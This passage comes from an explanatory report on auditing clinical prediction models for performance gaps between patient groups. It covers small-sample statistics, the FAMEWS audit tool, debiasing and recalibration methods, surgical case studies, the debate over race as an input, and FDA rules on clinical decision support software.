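| Have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70% | about 290 in each group | about 14,500 in each group |

An ethnic minority that makes up 5% of a hospital's patients might include 500 surgical patients a year, 10 of whom get pneumonia. If the model flags 8 of those 10, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%. To estimate the sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points, the hospital would need 246 pneumonias, which would take about 25 years to collect.

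The false-positive rate is much easier to measure, because 490 of the 500 patients do not get pneumonia. If the model flags 98 of them, the rate is 20%, with an interval of about 17% to 24%. At the 5% threshold, the net benefit is 8/500 − (98/500)/19, or about 5.7 per 1,000 patients. But one year of local data is too little to rule out a true sensitivity at the bottom of its range, in which case the net benefit would be about zero and the flags would not help this group overall.

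The hospital can get more data by pooling. Twenty-five similar hospitals could collect 250 pneumonias in this group within a year. The pooled figure describes the average hospital, however, so each should also check its own result and how much results vary between hospitals. Pooling several years has a similar weakness, because a model's performance can change over time, as it did among the veterans. Combining all minorities into one "non-White" group produces larger numbers but can hide opposite errors in two of the groups within it. A hospital can also ask the developer for group results from a larger data set and check that its own patients' results don't contradict them.

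Statistical shrinkage is another option. It combines a small group's result with the overall result and gives the group more weight as its events accumulate:

shrunken estimate = [n / (n + k)] × group's result + [k / (n + k)] × overall result

Here n is the number of events in the group, and k is larger when groups tend to be alike. Suppose k is 30 and the model catches 80% of pneumonias overall but 5 of 10 in the minority group. The shrunken estimate for that group is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 80%, or 72.5%. If the group had 300 pneumonias and the model caught half of them, the estimate would be about 53%.

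Shrinkage stops a hospital from overreacting to two or three unlucky patients, and on average it gives more accurate estimates across many groups. But it also makes real gaps look smaller, especially for the groups that differ most from the rest, and a fairness check is meant to find those gaps. The hospital should report the raw counts and their interval next to the shrunken estimate, and explain how it chose k.

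### "No significant difference"

Suppose the model detects 6 of the 10 pneumonias in the minority group (60% sensitivity) and 152 of the 190 among everyone else (80%). With so few events, a test will usually miss even a large gap, and this difference is not statistically significant. An auditor who reported "no significant difference between ethnic groups" would be correct, but a reader could easily take that to mean the model works equally well for both.

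To show that a model works about equally well for a patient group, the hospital first decides the largest deficit it could accept, say 10 points of sensitivity, and then calculates a confidence interval for the gap. The model passes for that group if the whole interval is better than the limit and fails if the whole interval is worse. If the interval includes the limit, the result is undecided.

The intervals from the study of veterans show how this differs from a significance test. The readmission model passes for Black patients because a deficit of more than 2.4 points is unlikely. The results for women are undecided for both models. The death model showed no significant gap between the sexes, but the deficit in women could be as large as 22.5 points. The readmission model's deficit in women was significant, but its interval of 7.3 to 22.2 points extends to both sides of the limit.

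### Limits for action

A limit should reflect what happens to patients. In the pneumonia example, a deficit of 10 points means that the model fails to flag one more in every ten patients who are about to get pneumonia. The hospital might also require that every group have a ratio of actual to predicted pneumonias between 0.8 and 1.25 and a net benefit above zero. Other hospitals could reasonably choose different numbers, and the limits should be stricter for a model that influences whether patients are offered surgery.

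The intensive-care audit shows what can happen when fixed limits meet real data. Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged any group whose AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall 0.897, or whose average predicted risk differed from the actual death rate by more than 0.02 (two percentage points). Five of the 18 groups crossed a limit:

| Group | Patients | Died | Reason for flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | AUROC 0.853 |
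| Mixed medical and surgical unit | 1,559 | 12.4% | AUROC 0.857 |
| Black or African American | 895 | 7.7% | Risk 2.4 points too high |
| Race "other" or "unknown" | 1,826 | 16.7% | Risk 3.0 points too low |
| "Other" type of unit | 819 | 2.4% | Risk 2.2 points too high |

The flag for patients over 80 is a reason to look for better predictors, but it does not necessarily mean the model fails them. Age was the model's strongest predictor, and it helps little in ranking patients who are all old. Their average predicted risk was within half a percentage point of their actual death rate, so a family asking about an 85-year-old's chances would not, on average, get a misleading figure.

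The rule also did not account for uncertainty. Patients in the medical unit passed with an AUROC of 0.8673, just above the cut-off of 0.8669, although their interval ran from 0.846 to 0.887. Hispanic patients passed at 0.878, but only about 28 of them died, and their interval went down to 0.808. For Asian patients, the predicted risk was 1.8 points too low, just within the limit, but with 33 deaths, chance alone could move that figure by three or four points either way. The rule with three possible results would class all three groups as undecided.

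The two-point calibration limit would be far too loose for many surgical complications. If 2% of a group get pneumonia, a model that gave everyone in the group a risk of zero would be only two points out, so it would pass. In the "other" type of unit, the model predicted about 4.5% deaths when 2.4% of patients died, and this nearly twofold error only just triggered a flag. A ratio of actual to predicted events would catch such errors. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. When the team tested the model at other hospitals, the average gaps were small, but the model overestimated risk by up to 16.7 points in the tenth of patients at highest risk.

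Ismukhamedova and colleagues propose recalibrating the model for Black patients and for those of other or unknown race before anyone uses it. The correction for patients of other or unknown race might not work at another hospital, because it depends on why the race field is blank. Their audit left out sensitivity and false positives at a treatment threshold, so a hospital could not use it to estimate how many patients in each group would miss out on care.

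### The silent trial

Past records differ from what a model receives in use on a ward. In the Boston data, 11% of the bedside measurements charted in the first six hours did not reach the database until those six hours were over. Ismukhamedova and colleagues removed them because a live model could not have used them. Developers who check only the charted time would be testing the model on information it won't have in use.

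Differences in how hospitals handle missing values can do more damage. The same team applied its model to records from 208 American hospitals, where it could match only 18.4% of the inputs. When missing values were filled in by different rules in training and testing, the AUROC was 0.59 and the average predicted risk was 33 points too high. When the rule was the same, the AUROC was 0.73 and the average predicted risk was 2 points too high. This kind of mistake would affect patients with the sparsest records most.

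In a three-month silent trial, the pneumonia model would score about 2,500 patients. Of these, 125 would belong to the minority, and two or three of those 125 would get pneumonia. So few cases are far from enough to measure sensitivity in that group, but the trial can still show whether inputs are missing more often for some patients, whether scores arrive in time for the physiotherapist's round, and whether the model flags about the same share of each group as it did in past records. If it flagged 20% of the minority in past records and flags 45% now, something is wrong, and the hospital can find the cause before the model affects any patient.

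### The decision and the monitoring

The hospital then makes a decision and records who made it. The record should give the threshold, the groups and the reasons for choosing them, the limits, and every result, including the undecided ones. How the hospital acts on an undecided result should depend on the harm the model could do. Extra physiotherapy does little harm, and staff can still offer it to patients the model does not flag, so the hospital could reasonably launch the pneumonia model and keep collecting data on the minority. If a high score could lead to a patient being denied an operation, the hospital should wait for better evidence before launching the model.

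The monitoring plan should say what staff will count, how often, and who can switch the model off. Each month, the hospital can check what share of each group was flagged, what share had missing inputs, and how soon the physiotherapist came after a flag. Measuring sensitivity in small groups requires running totals over several years. Because physiotherapy will change the outcomes, the plan should also include regular reviews of patients who got pneumonia without being flagged. A software update or a change in how doctors diagnose pneumonia should trigger a new check.

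### What the guidelines ask about groups

No guideline considered here prescribes this whole procedure. TRIPOD+AI lists what researchers should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers questions for judging how well researchers built and tested a model. It also describes STANDING Together, an initiative that sets standards for the diversity of health data.

| | What it covers | What it asks about groups | What it leaves open |
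|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting a study | Known health inequalities, consistent outcome assessment, and performance with confidence intervals in "key subgroups" | Which groups are key, which measures to use and how large a gap is acceptable |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging a model and the study that tested it | Whether the patients are representative, and whether researchers assessed predictors and outcomes in a similar way for everyone | Whether to compare results between groups at all |
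| STANDING Together | The data behind a model | Whether the data include people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, health conditions and places, in line with the intended patients | How well the model must work for each of them |

These gaps are partly deliberate. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. Researchers could therefore meet the reporting item by calling sex the key subgroup and reporting performance by sex alone.

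Moons and colleagues say they built fairness into all four sections of PROBAST+AI, but none of its 34 questions requires reviewers to check whether a study reports performance by group. Reviewers could judge a study to have a low risk of bias even if it reported only overall figures. Moons and colleagues also treat the imprecision of a small sample as separate from bias, so a study with a low risk of bias can still be far too small to show how well a model works for a minority. They warn that data analysis alone may not reveal unfairness, and that the final test comes when clinicians use the model.

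Researchers do not always follow even the flexible items. *TRIPOD+AI* includes one on any methods used to address fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* reviewed nine studies of models that read pathology reports. Six did not address this item, and only one reported it fully. These studies are from another field and provide little evidence about surgery, but a hospital should not expect a published paper to contain the group results it needs.

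### FAMEWS, an audit tool for early-warning systems

An early-warning system gives each patient a new score every few minutes or hours, so a single table of flagged and unflagged patients does not describe it well. *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a free audit tool for such systems, built at ETH Zurich using models that predict organ failure in intensive care. The user supplies the model's predictions, the actual outcomes and the patient groups, which can be clinical (such as the reason for admission) as well as demographic.

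The FAMEWS tool compares each group with all other patients on standard measures, including calibration, sensitivity and false positives. It also measures the share of events that had at least one correct alarm beforehand, because one alarm is enough to bring a doctor, and how early the first correct alarm came. Two groups could each have 80% of their events detected, but with eight hours' warning in one group and one hour in the other. A patient who deteriorates three hours after arrival can get at most three hours' warning, so FAMEWS compares warning times only among events that allowed similar notice.

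Other parts of the tool help identify causes. The Zurich team's label for circulatory failure depends on blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. FAMEWS compares these values across groups, including among patients who never had an event. If healthy members of one group tend to have lower blood pressure, the definition may count too many of them as having circulatory failure. FAMEWS also checks whether staff measured some groups less often than expected and whether the model performs worse when measurements are missing. Finally, it shows which inputs matter most in each group, since developers who simplify a model may drop one that matters mainly for a minority.

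A hospital can run the main comparison on a commercial product without access to its inner workings, because the comparison needs only predictions and outcomes. FAMEWS puts all the results into one PDF for developers, clinicians and regulators. Hoche and colleagues also tested it on a second intensive-care database and on models of respiratory failure, but not on surgical wards. They acknowledge that it cannot measure what happens to patients once staff act on the alarms.

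By default, FAMEWS analyses any group with at least one patient who had an event, which is far too few. To test for a difference between groups, it draws 100 random resamples of the same patients and compares the groups' results across them, as if each resample were new data. Suppose a model catches 52 of 64 events in one group and 50 of 64 in another. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the test in FAMEWS probably would. A hospital that uses the tool should set a much higher minimum number of events and judge each gap by its confidence interval.

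## What can be done when a model works less well for one group?

If the hospital finds that its pneumonia model misses more cases in women than in men, the developers can change the data, the training or the output, and the hospital can limit how staff use the model or refuse to use it. Ahmed stresses that the right choice depends on the cause of the gap. For example, if women's records lack relevant information, a lower cut-off will flag more women but will not make the model better at identifying which of them are about to fall ill.

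### Better data and better labels

If a model's training data include too few patients from a group, registries can recruit community hospitals that don't yet contribute. Hospitals that cannot share records can use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the resulting model updates.

Developers can check in advance whether data from more patients would help by training the model on a quarter, then half, then all of the group's records, and seeing whether its performance in that group is still improving. If it has levelled off, they need different information about each patient, such as a better scan. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) argues for adding such information rather than forcing parity between groups. A shared threshold or a parity rule gives the model no new information about how the members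 of a group differ.

If the outcome label is wrong, developers should replace it before they try anything else. Instead of readmissions, a model could predict complications that nurses find by phoning every patient 30 days after surgery, including patients who never came back. The St Louis researchers could drop the fixed rise in creatinine from their definition of kidney injury, retrain their models on the percentage rise alone and see whether the gap between the sexes narrows. Ahmed warns that when a gap comes from the labels, adjusting the model may leave it in place and make calibration worse.

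### Reweighing and constraints during training

Reweighing, which Davoudi and colleagues tried on their pain model, gives each patient a weight in training that depends on their group and outcome:

weight = (share of patients in the group × share of patients with the outcome) / share of patients with both

If two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a complication, patients with the complication get a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.05, or 1.5, in group A and 0.75 in group B. In the weighted data, the complication rate is 15% in both groups, so group membership alone does not predict complications.

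Weighting the training data so that both groups have the same complication rate is useful if the recorded difference in rates is false, for instance because doctors miss pneumonias in group A. If the difference is real, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to overestimate risk in group A and underestimate it in group B. A simpler scheme gives every member of a small group the same extra weight. This increases the group's influence on the model without changing the group's complication rate, so it suits a group whose only problem is that it has too few patients in the data.

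Developers can also build fairness into training, for example by adding a penalty for gaps between groups. In adversarial debiasing, a second network is trained to predict each patient's group from the model's predictions, and the model is penalised when those guesses are correct. The exponentiated gradient method retrains the model repeatedly, each time changing how much each patient counts in training to reduce the remaining gap. These methods make most sense when several models are about equally accurate but some have smaller gaps than others. They cannot supply missing information, and Pfohl and colleagues found that strong penalties usually made predictions worse for everyone.

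Ahmed summarises a 2024 comparison of three methods on healthcare data, which used the four-fifths ratio. None reached 0.8:

| | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.7% | 0.28 |
| Reweighing | 88.0% | 0.52 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 60.0% | 0.76 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 75.5% | 0.34 |

The method with the best ratio lost 17 points of accuracy. Reweighing gained 11 points, which is surprising because it makes the training data less like the real patients. The gain may come more from the type of model the researchers used with reweighing than from reweighing itself.

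### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks after training. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b, in each group:

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of original risk

The first number moves all the group's predicted risks up or down, and the second spreads them out or pulls them together. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor and colleagues measured the second number, called the calibration slope, for their model without race. It was 1.00, the ideal value, for all patients together, but 1.51 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). The model's predictions for Black patients were too close together, so it overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk patients.

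Recalibration suits a model that ranks a group's patients well but overestimates or underestimates their risk. It does not change the order of patients within the group, so it cannot improve a low AUROC. It needs enough events to estimate its parameters and a reliable record of each patient's group. If the outcome label is wrong, recalibration will make the predictions match the wrong outcome more closely.

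A hospital can leave the model's predicted risks unchanged but use a different threshold for acting on them in each group. Suppose it lowers the pneumonia model's threshold for women from 5% to 3%. The model will catch more pneumonias in women, but if its predicted risks are accurate, a woman with a 4% risk will get extra physiotherapy and a man with the same risk will not. That difference is hard to defend when there is enough physiotherapy for everyone who would benefit.

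Separate thresholds make more sense when the model's risk estimates are wrong for one group and the hospital cannot change a commercial product's formula. If the model estimates every woman's risk at half its true value, a threshold of 2.5% for women selects those whose true risk is at least 5%. In the United States, civil-rights law may limit both recalibration and thresholds that depend on a patient's race or sex.

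### Restricting the model or leaving it out

A hospital can restrict a model to the decisions and patients for which it has good evidence. It might use a score to offer extra physiotherapy but forbid surgeons from using it to refuse an operation. It could also hide the score for a group in which the model fails, as long as those patients can still get the care that the score is used to offer. For the pneumonia model, a physiotherapist could assess everyone in that group in person.

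If the net benefit in a group is below zero and nobody can correct the model, the hospital should not use it for that group. If patients from different groups also compete for the same places, the hospital should not use the model for anyone, unless its present way of choosing patients is even worse for the group. If it hides only this group's scores, flagged patients from other groups could take all the places.

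### A test in bladder cancer

Two surgical studies have tested these methods. For *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, researchers at New York University used a national cancer database to predict which patients would die within five years of bladder removal. Of the 16,481 patients, 77% were men, 91.5% were White, 5% were Black, 2.3% were Hispanic and 1.2% were Asian. The researchers trained several models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest. They chose a gradient-boosting model because it had the best F1-score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

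The team measured fairness with the equalised odds ratio. To calculate it, they divided the lowest sensitivity in any group by the highest, did the same for the false-positive rate, and took the smaller result. A ratio of 1 means that error rates are equal across groups. They chose this measure because death is an objective outcome and because they considered correct and false predictions of death equally important.

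They then tried three corrections. The first, a "correlation remover", adjusted the inputs before training to remove whatever sex and race could predict about them. For example, Black patients were younger on average, and the adjustment would remove that difference. The other two were the exponentiated gradient method and a separate threshold for each group.

| | Equalised odds ratio | F1-score | Sensitivity for death | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
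|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.619 | 0.860 | 97.0% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| Correlation remover | 0.750 | 0.861 | 96.6% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.667 | 0.861 | 96.3% | 80.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.750 | 0.847 | 95.8% | 88.9% | 74.2% |

The team selected the correlation remover and put the resulting model online as a fair survival calculator. By these figures, fairness improved with almost no loss of performance.

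But the original model was barely useful. About 75% of the patients died within five years, so predicting death for everyone would have given an accuracy of 74.6% and an F1-score of 0.854. The model did only slightly better, and it predicted death for 83% of the patients who survived. With separate thresholds, that share rose to 89% and accuracy fell to just below 74.6%.

The improvement in the ratio is also uncertain, because the smallest group can determine it. The database had 48 Asian women, of whom about ten would have been in the test set, and about three of those would have survived. Changing the prediction for one survivor would move that group's false-positive rate by about 33 percentage points. The team published confidence intervals for overall performance but not for the equalised odds ratio.

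For Asian women, the F1-score was unchanged by correction, at 0.824. If seven of ten women died, predicting death for all ten would give the same score. For Black men, it fell from 0.907 to 0.904. Black men had the highest death rate, 80%, which by itself raises the F1-score, and the researchers accept that this may partly explain why the model seemed to work best for them. The study did not report calibration, which matters most to a patient choosing treatment. It therefore gives little reason to think that any group received better predictions.

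### A test in spinal surgery

*Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction* describes FAIR-MTL, a method that partly separates the model by group. Yuan, Tamo and colleagues used the records of 2,059 patients with scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, who had some of their vertebrae fused. The model predicted whether a patient would have zero, one, two, or at least three complications.

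One method sorts patients into clusters by age and sex. All patients then pass through the same layers of a neural network, which learn what the clusters have in common. Each cluster has a separate final section that makes the prediction. During training, patients in smaller clusters count for more. The design suits a group whose risk factors affect outcomes differently but which has too few patients to train its own model.

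The researchers tested the method on about 420 patients and compared it with an ordinary neural network:

| | Ordinary network | FAIR-MTL |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, all patients | 77% | 75% |
| Accuracy, women | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, men | 83.2% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, 18 and under | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, 19 to 35 | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy, 36 to 50 | 75.4% | 74.2% |
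| Accuracy, 51 and over | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Equalised odds gap by sex | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| Equalised odds gap by age | 0.444 | 0.148 |

FAIR-MTL reduced the gaps in error rates, especially by age, but accuracy fell in all four age groups, most of all in the group where it had been highest. The accuracy gap between the sexes narrowed from about eight points to two, mainly because accuracy fell for men. The gain for women amounts to two or three patients in the test set. A random forest had a slightly smaller error gap by sex than FAIR-MTL (0.087), but a much larger one by age (0.380).

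The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the extra weight for small clusters, the gap by age was 0.397, so the weighting accounted for most of the reduction in that gap. But it also widened the gap by sex, from 0.054 to 0.094. Reweighing the pain model by deprivation similarly made it less fair by race.

A second test, on South Korean surgical records, was more encouraging. FAIR-MTL had the highest overall accuracy in predicting death, 89.9%. In patients aged 75 and over, its accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 71% to 79% for the other models, but in patients under 35 it was less accurate than they were (91% against 96%). Because 86% of all patients had the same outcome, accuracy is a poor measure of how many deaths each model correctly predicted.

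The clusters depended only on age and sex, the two characteristics tested, so the method could not directly help a racial minority whose risks the model estimated poorly.

### When equal means worse

The spinal fusion model became fairer partly by becoming less accurate for patients it had served well. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that such a loss is sometimes unavoidable. A calibrated model can rarely have equal rates of both false positives and false negatives across groups, so they studied what happens when a model stays calibrated and equalises only one of the two.

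One way to measure a model's errors is by the average risk it predicts for patients who go on to have a complication. Suppose a model is calibrated in both groups, and this average is 30% in group A and 50% in group B. The model therefore predicts complications better in group B. If nobody can improve it for group A, the only way to make the averages equal is to lower group B's.

Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing some patients in group B at random and replacing their predictions with the group's base rate, 20%. Calibration survives, because 20% of those patients do have the complication. The share of patients who must lose their prediction is:

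share = (average in B − average in A) / (average in B − base rate in B)

In this example, (50 − 30) / (50 − 20), or two-thirds, of the patients in group B would lose their individual prediction, and no one in group A would be better off.

The other kind of error also becomes less equal. Before the change, patients who stay well have an average predicted risk of about 8% in group A and 12.5% in group B. The change raises group B's average to 17.5%. Sometimes the method cannot work. If the average predicted risk for patients with the complication were only 15% in group A, even giving everyone in group B the base rate would lower group B's average only to 20%.

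Pleiss and colleagues encountered this problem with COMPAS, the criminal risk score. Their results were better in a test on heart disease in 906 adults, where they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The combined cost of errors was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older people, so the method had to withhold few predictions. Even then, the mix of missed cases and false alarms could differ between the two age groups.

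Withholding predictions by lottery would be hard to justify to patients, and Pleiss and colleagues themselves call it unsatisfactory. They also proved that any other way of meeting both conditions would make at least as many errors, though it might spread them differently. The proof assumes that the model for the worse-served group is already as good as it can be. They therefore recommend collecting more data or better predictors for that group, which can reduce the gap without harming anyone.

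There is more room for compromise when staff act at a single cut-off. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proved that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a cut-off shared by all groups. For example, the model described earlier, which caught 80% of complications and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients in both groups, could give flagged patients a risk of 47% in group A and 67% in group B, and unflagged patients 2% and 5%. Those are the true rates, so the score is calibrated, and a 20% cut-off produces equal error rates. This score might be good enough for assigning monitored beds, but it would be poor for consent, because everyone in a group would hear one of only two numbers.

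### Should race be an input?

Adding or removing race is the most disputed way of changing a model. The best-known case against including it is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), in which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones criticised clinical formulas that adjust for race. One of their examples was the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator, which estimated a 0.492% risk of death for a low-risk White patient having a coronary bypass. Changing the patient's race to Black raised the estimate by nearly a fifth, to 0.586%. Vyas and colleagues warned that such differences could steer minority patients away from surgery.

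When a model includes race, its forecasts can also reflect unequal care. In the spinal infection model by Hopkins and colleagues, being White lowered the predicted risk of infection. If that is because White patients in those hospitals got better wound care, the forecast may be accurate, but surgeons who read it as a fact about patients' bodies will see no reason to improve the care of other patients. If surgeons instead use the forecast to check the wounds of high-risk patients more often, they could reduce the disparity.

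The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020) answered Vyas and colleagues in a letter to Congress. It said that the two bypass estimates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, or about one death in 1,000 operations, and that no surgeon would refuse a patient over that difference. It also reported that some of its models would systematically underestimate Black patients' risk if they left out race, even if they included an indicator of low income. Surgeons would then knowingly give Black patients false figures when seeking their consent. Hospitals that treat many Black patients would appear to have more deaths than expected, and might start avoiding those patients.

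The Society was defending its own product, but independent evidence supports its point about calibration. When Khor and colleagues added race and ethnicity to their cancer recurrence model, the calibration slope for Black patients improved from 1.51 to 1.09. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, a study of eligibility for lung-cancer screening, found that omitting race barely affects predictions for White people, who supply most of the data, but worsens calibration for minorities. When race was removed from an earlier lung-cancer model for use outside the United States, fewer of the Black people who later developed the disease would have qualified for screening.

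Including race in a model can also help when one group's records are less reliable. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared two models of colorectal cancer risk. One ignored race, while the other could give a recorded family history of cancer a different weight for Black patients. If doctors record family history less completely for Black patients, a model that ignores race will underestimate the risk for those whose entry is blank.

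The Society's argument about hospital ratings is weaker than its argument about consent. If Black patients die more often because some hospitals treat them worse, a model that includes race will count those extra deaths as expected, and the ratings will hide the poor care. Including race can therefore be necessary for giving a patient an accurate estimate of risk but wrong for rating a hospital.

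### What happened after race was removed

A woman who has had a caesarean can try labour next time or schedule another caesarean. In 2007 a research network released a calculator that estimated her chance of a vaginal birth. It gave Black and Latina women scores 5 to 15 points lower, according to the UCSF Bixby Center. Some clinicians treated 60% as a cut-off, because women with lower scores had more complications if they tried labour than if they scheduled surgery. In interviews and recorded consultations for *Automating Racism*, clinicians who applied strict cut-offs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients towards repeat caesareans.

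In *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery in term gestations*, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) used the records of 11,687 women to build a version of the prediction model without race. The new version included treatment for high blood pressure as a predictor. Its AUROC was 0.75, the same as the old version's, and its calibration was excellent overall.

Tests at single hospitals mostly support removing race from the calculator. *Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth* (Nittur, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) covered 225 women who had tried labour, 83 of whom were Black or Hispanic. Of those 83, 76% succeeded. The old calculator had put their average chance of success at 60% and the new one put it at 69%, so removing race cut the underestimate from 16 points to seven. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth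 after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) also found that the new version was better calibrated in 457 women, but only about 37 of them were Black.

*Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, a conference abstract, reports a contrary result from Atlanta. McNealey, Steimle and Garcia applied both versions of the calculator to 451 women, 85% of them Black. The new version moved eight women above the 60% cut-off and 118 below it. The abstract does not compare the scores with the births that followed, so it cannot show which version was more accurate there.

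Removing race from the score had no visible effect on care nationally. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, compared American birth records from before and after the revision. The rates of trying labour and of vaginal birth did not change in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. One possible reason is that the score influenced decisions less than its critics feared. The Bixby Center reports that many women who wanted a vaginal birth did not base their decision on it.

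Hikade and colleagues also found that 67.0% of Black women who tried labour had a vaginal birth, compared with 77.2% of White women. The new calculator may account for this difference through weight, blood pressure and previous births, so the difference does not prove that it overestimates Black women's chances. A few dozen Black women at one or two hospitals are too few to show whether it does, so its calibration needs to be checked in a large national sample.

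The equation for kidney function involves a different trade-off. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and anaesthetists use the result when they choose drug doses. The 2009 version of the equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised a result of 18 to 21, and American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below.

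Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a version of the kidney function equation without race in 2021. Compared with direct measurement, the old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in other patients. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. Deleting the race multiplier from the old equation without changing anything else would have produced an underestimate of 7.1 in Black patients. The new equation's underestimate helped Black patients who needed a transplant, but it could lead to drug doses that are too low for some of them. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups. The American transplant network later told hospitals to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost under the old equation.

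Heart surgeons have no common policy on including race in risk models. EuroSCORE II does not use race, and a review of the same name discusses this omission among the score's limitations, citing evidence that early deaths after bypass surgery are 1.5 times as common in Black patients as in others. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept race in its models in 2020 but promised to remove it, or reduce its weight, when the data made this possible. It planned to add measures of neighbourhood deprivation and frailty, which might capture some of the risk for which race was a proxy.

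That approach may work if the measures are detailed enough. Two editors of *JAMA Cardiology*, quoted in MDedge, argued that models with detailed information on patients, neighbourhoods and hospitals no longer need race. The Society had tested only a crude marker of poverty when it reported that the association with race persisted. Until better measures are available, a heart surgery score that surgeons quote to patients should keep race if leaving it out clearly worsens calibration for the group concerned. The developers should publish the results with and without race, so that surgeons and patients can see how much difference it makes.

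## What do medical-device regulators ask for before a model is sold?

A hospital can refuse to use a model that works less well for some patient groups, but this protects only its own patients. A medical-device regulator can keep the model off the market, or make the developer test it in more groups first. It can do either only if the software counts as a medical device, so every regulator starts by deciding whether it does. That depends mainly on what the developer intends the software to do. Software that helps a clinician diagnose or treat a patient is usually a device, unless the law exempts it, while a program that books operating theatres is not.

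### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or advice for a decision about a patient. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) sets out the test. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

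1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a patient monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

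These conditions are law, but the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets them, is guidance and does not bind developers. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency revised the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment, and that the text never mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

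The revision loosened two points. The 2022 version expected software to offer a list of options, so a tool that recommended a single drug was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The agency also no longer rules out every risk score. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. Under this approach, which the FDA calls enforcement discretion, the agency may still regard the tool as a device and could resume enforcing the rules without a new law.

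The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. If a clinician has to act at once, the agency assumes there is no time to review the reasons, so the tool fails the fourth condition. The agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. Cooley objects that the only evidence the FDA cites for this is an aeronautics paper from 2004. In the Perioperative ORACLE trial, clinicians made the opposite mistake and stuck to their own estimates.

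None of the four conditions is about whether a tool works equally well in every group. The 2022 guidance did advise developers to tell clinicians about subgroups in which performance was untested or highly variable, and Covington reports that the 2026 version keeps the earlier advice on what clinicians need to see. A developer who follows this advice has to look for such subgroups. But if the tool is exempt, the FDA does not check the results before hospitals start using it.

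### Three perioperative tools

A preoperative risk calculator is the hardest of the three to classify. It meets the first condition if a surgeon types in facts such as age and diagnoses, and it resembles the cardiovascular example that the FDA has said it will not regulate. But Cooley lists software that predicts a patient's response to a clinical intervention among the tools that remain devices, and estimating complications after bowel surgery is close to predicting such a response. The case for regulation is stronger when a heart team uses a score to choose between open surgery and a catheter procedure, because the team is then comparing predicted responses to two treatments.

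The exemption also depends on how urgent the decision is. The FDA gives 24 hours as an example of a period short enough to count as an immediate response. The same formula could therefore be exempt in the clinic, where a surgeon planning an operation for next month has time to question its estimate, but count as a device in the emergency department, where a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a perforated bowel tonight does not. The exemption covers only tools for health professionals, so a version the developer intends patients to use at home would not qualify.

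The fourth condition is hard to meet with a calculator that uses gradient boosting. A surgeon can look up the weights in a regression, but can't trace a prediction through thousands of decision trees. The developer can describe the training data, inputs and test results in plain language. It is uncertain whether that is enough, and Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how AI products can meet the conditions.

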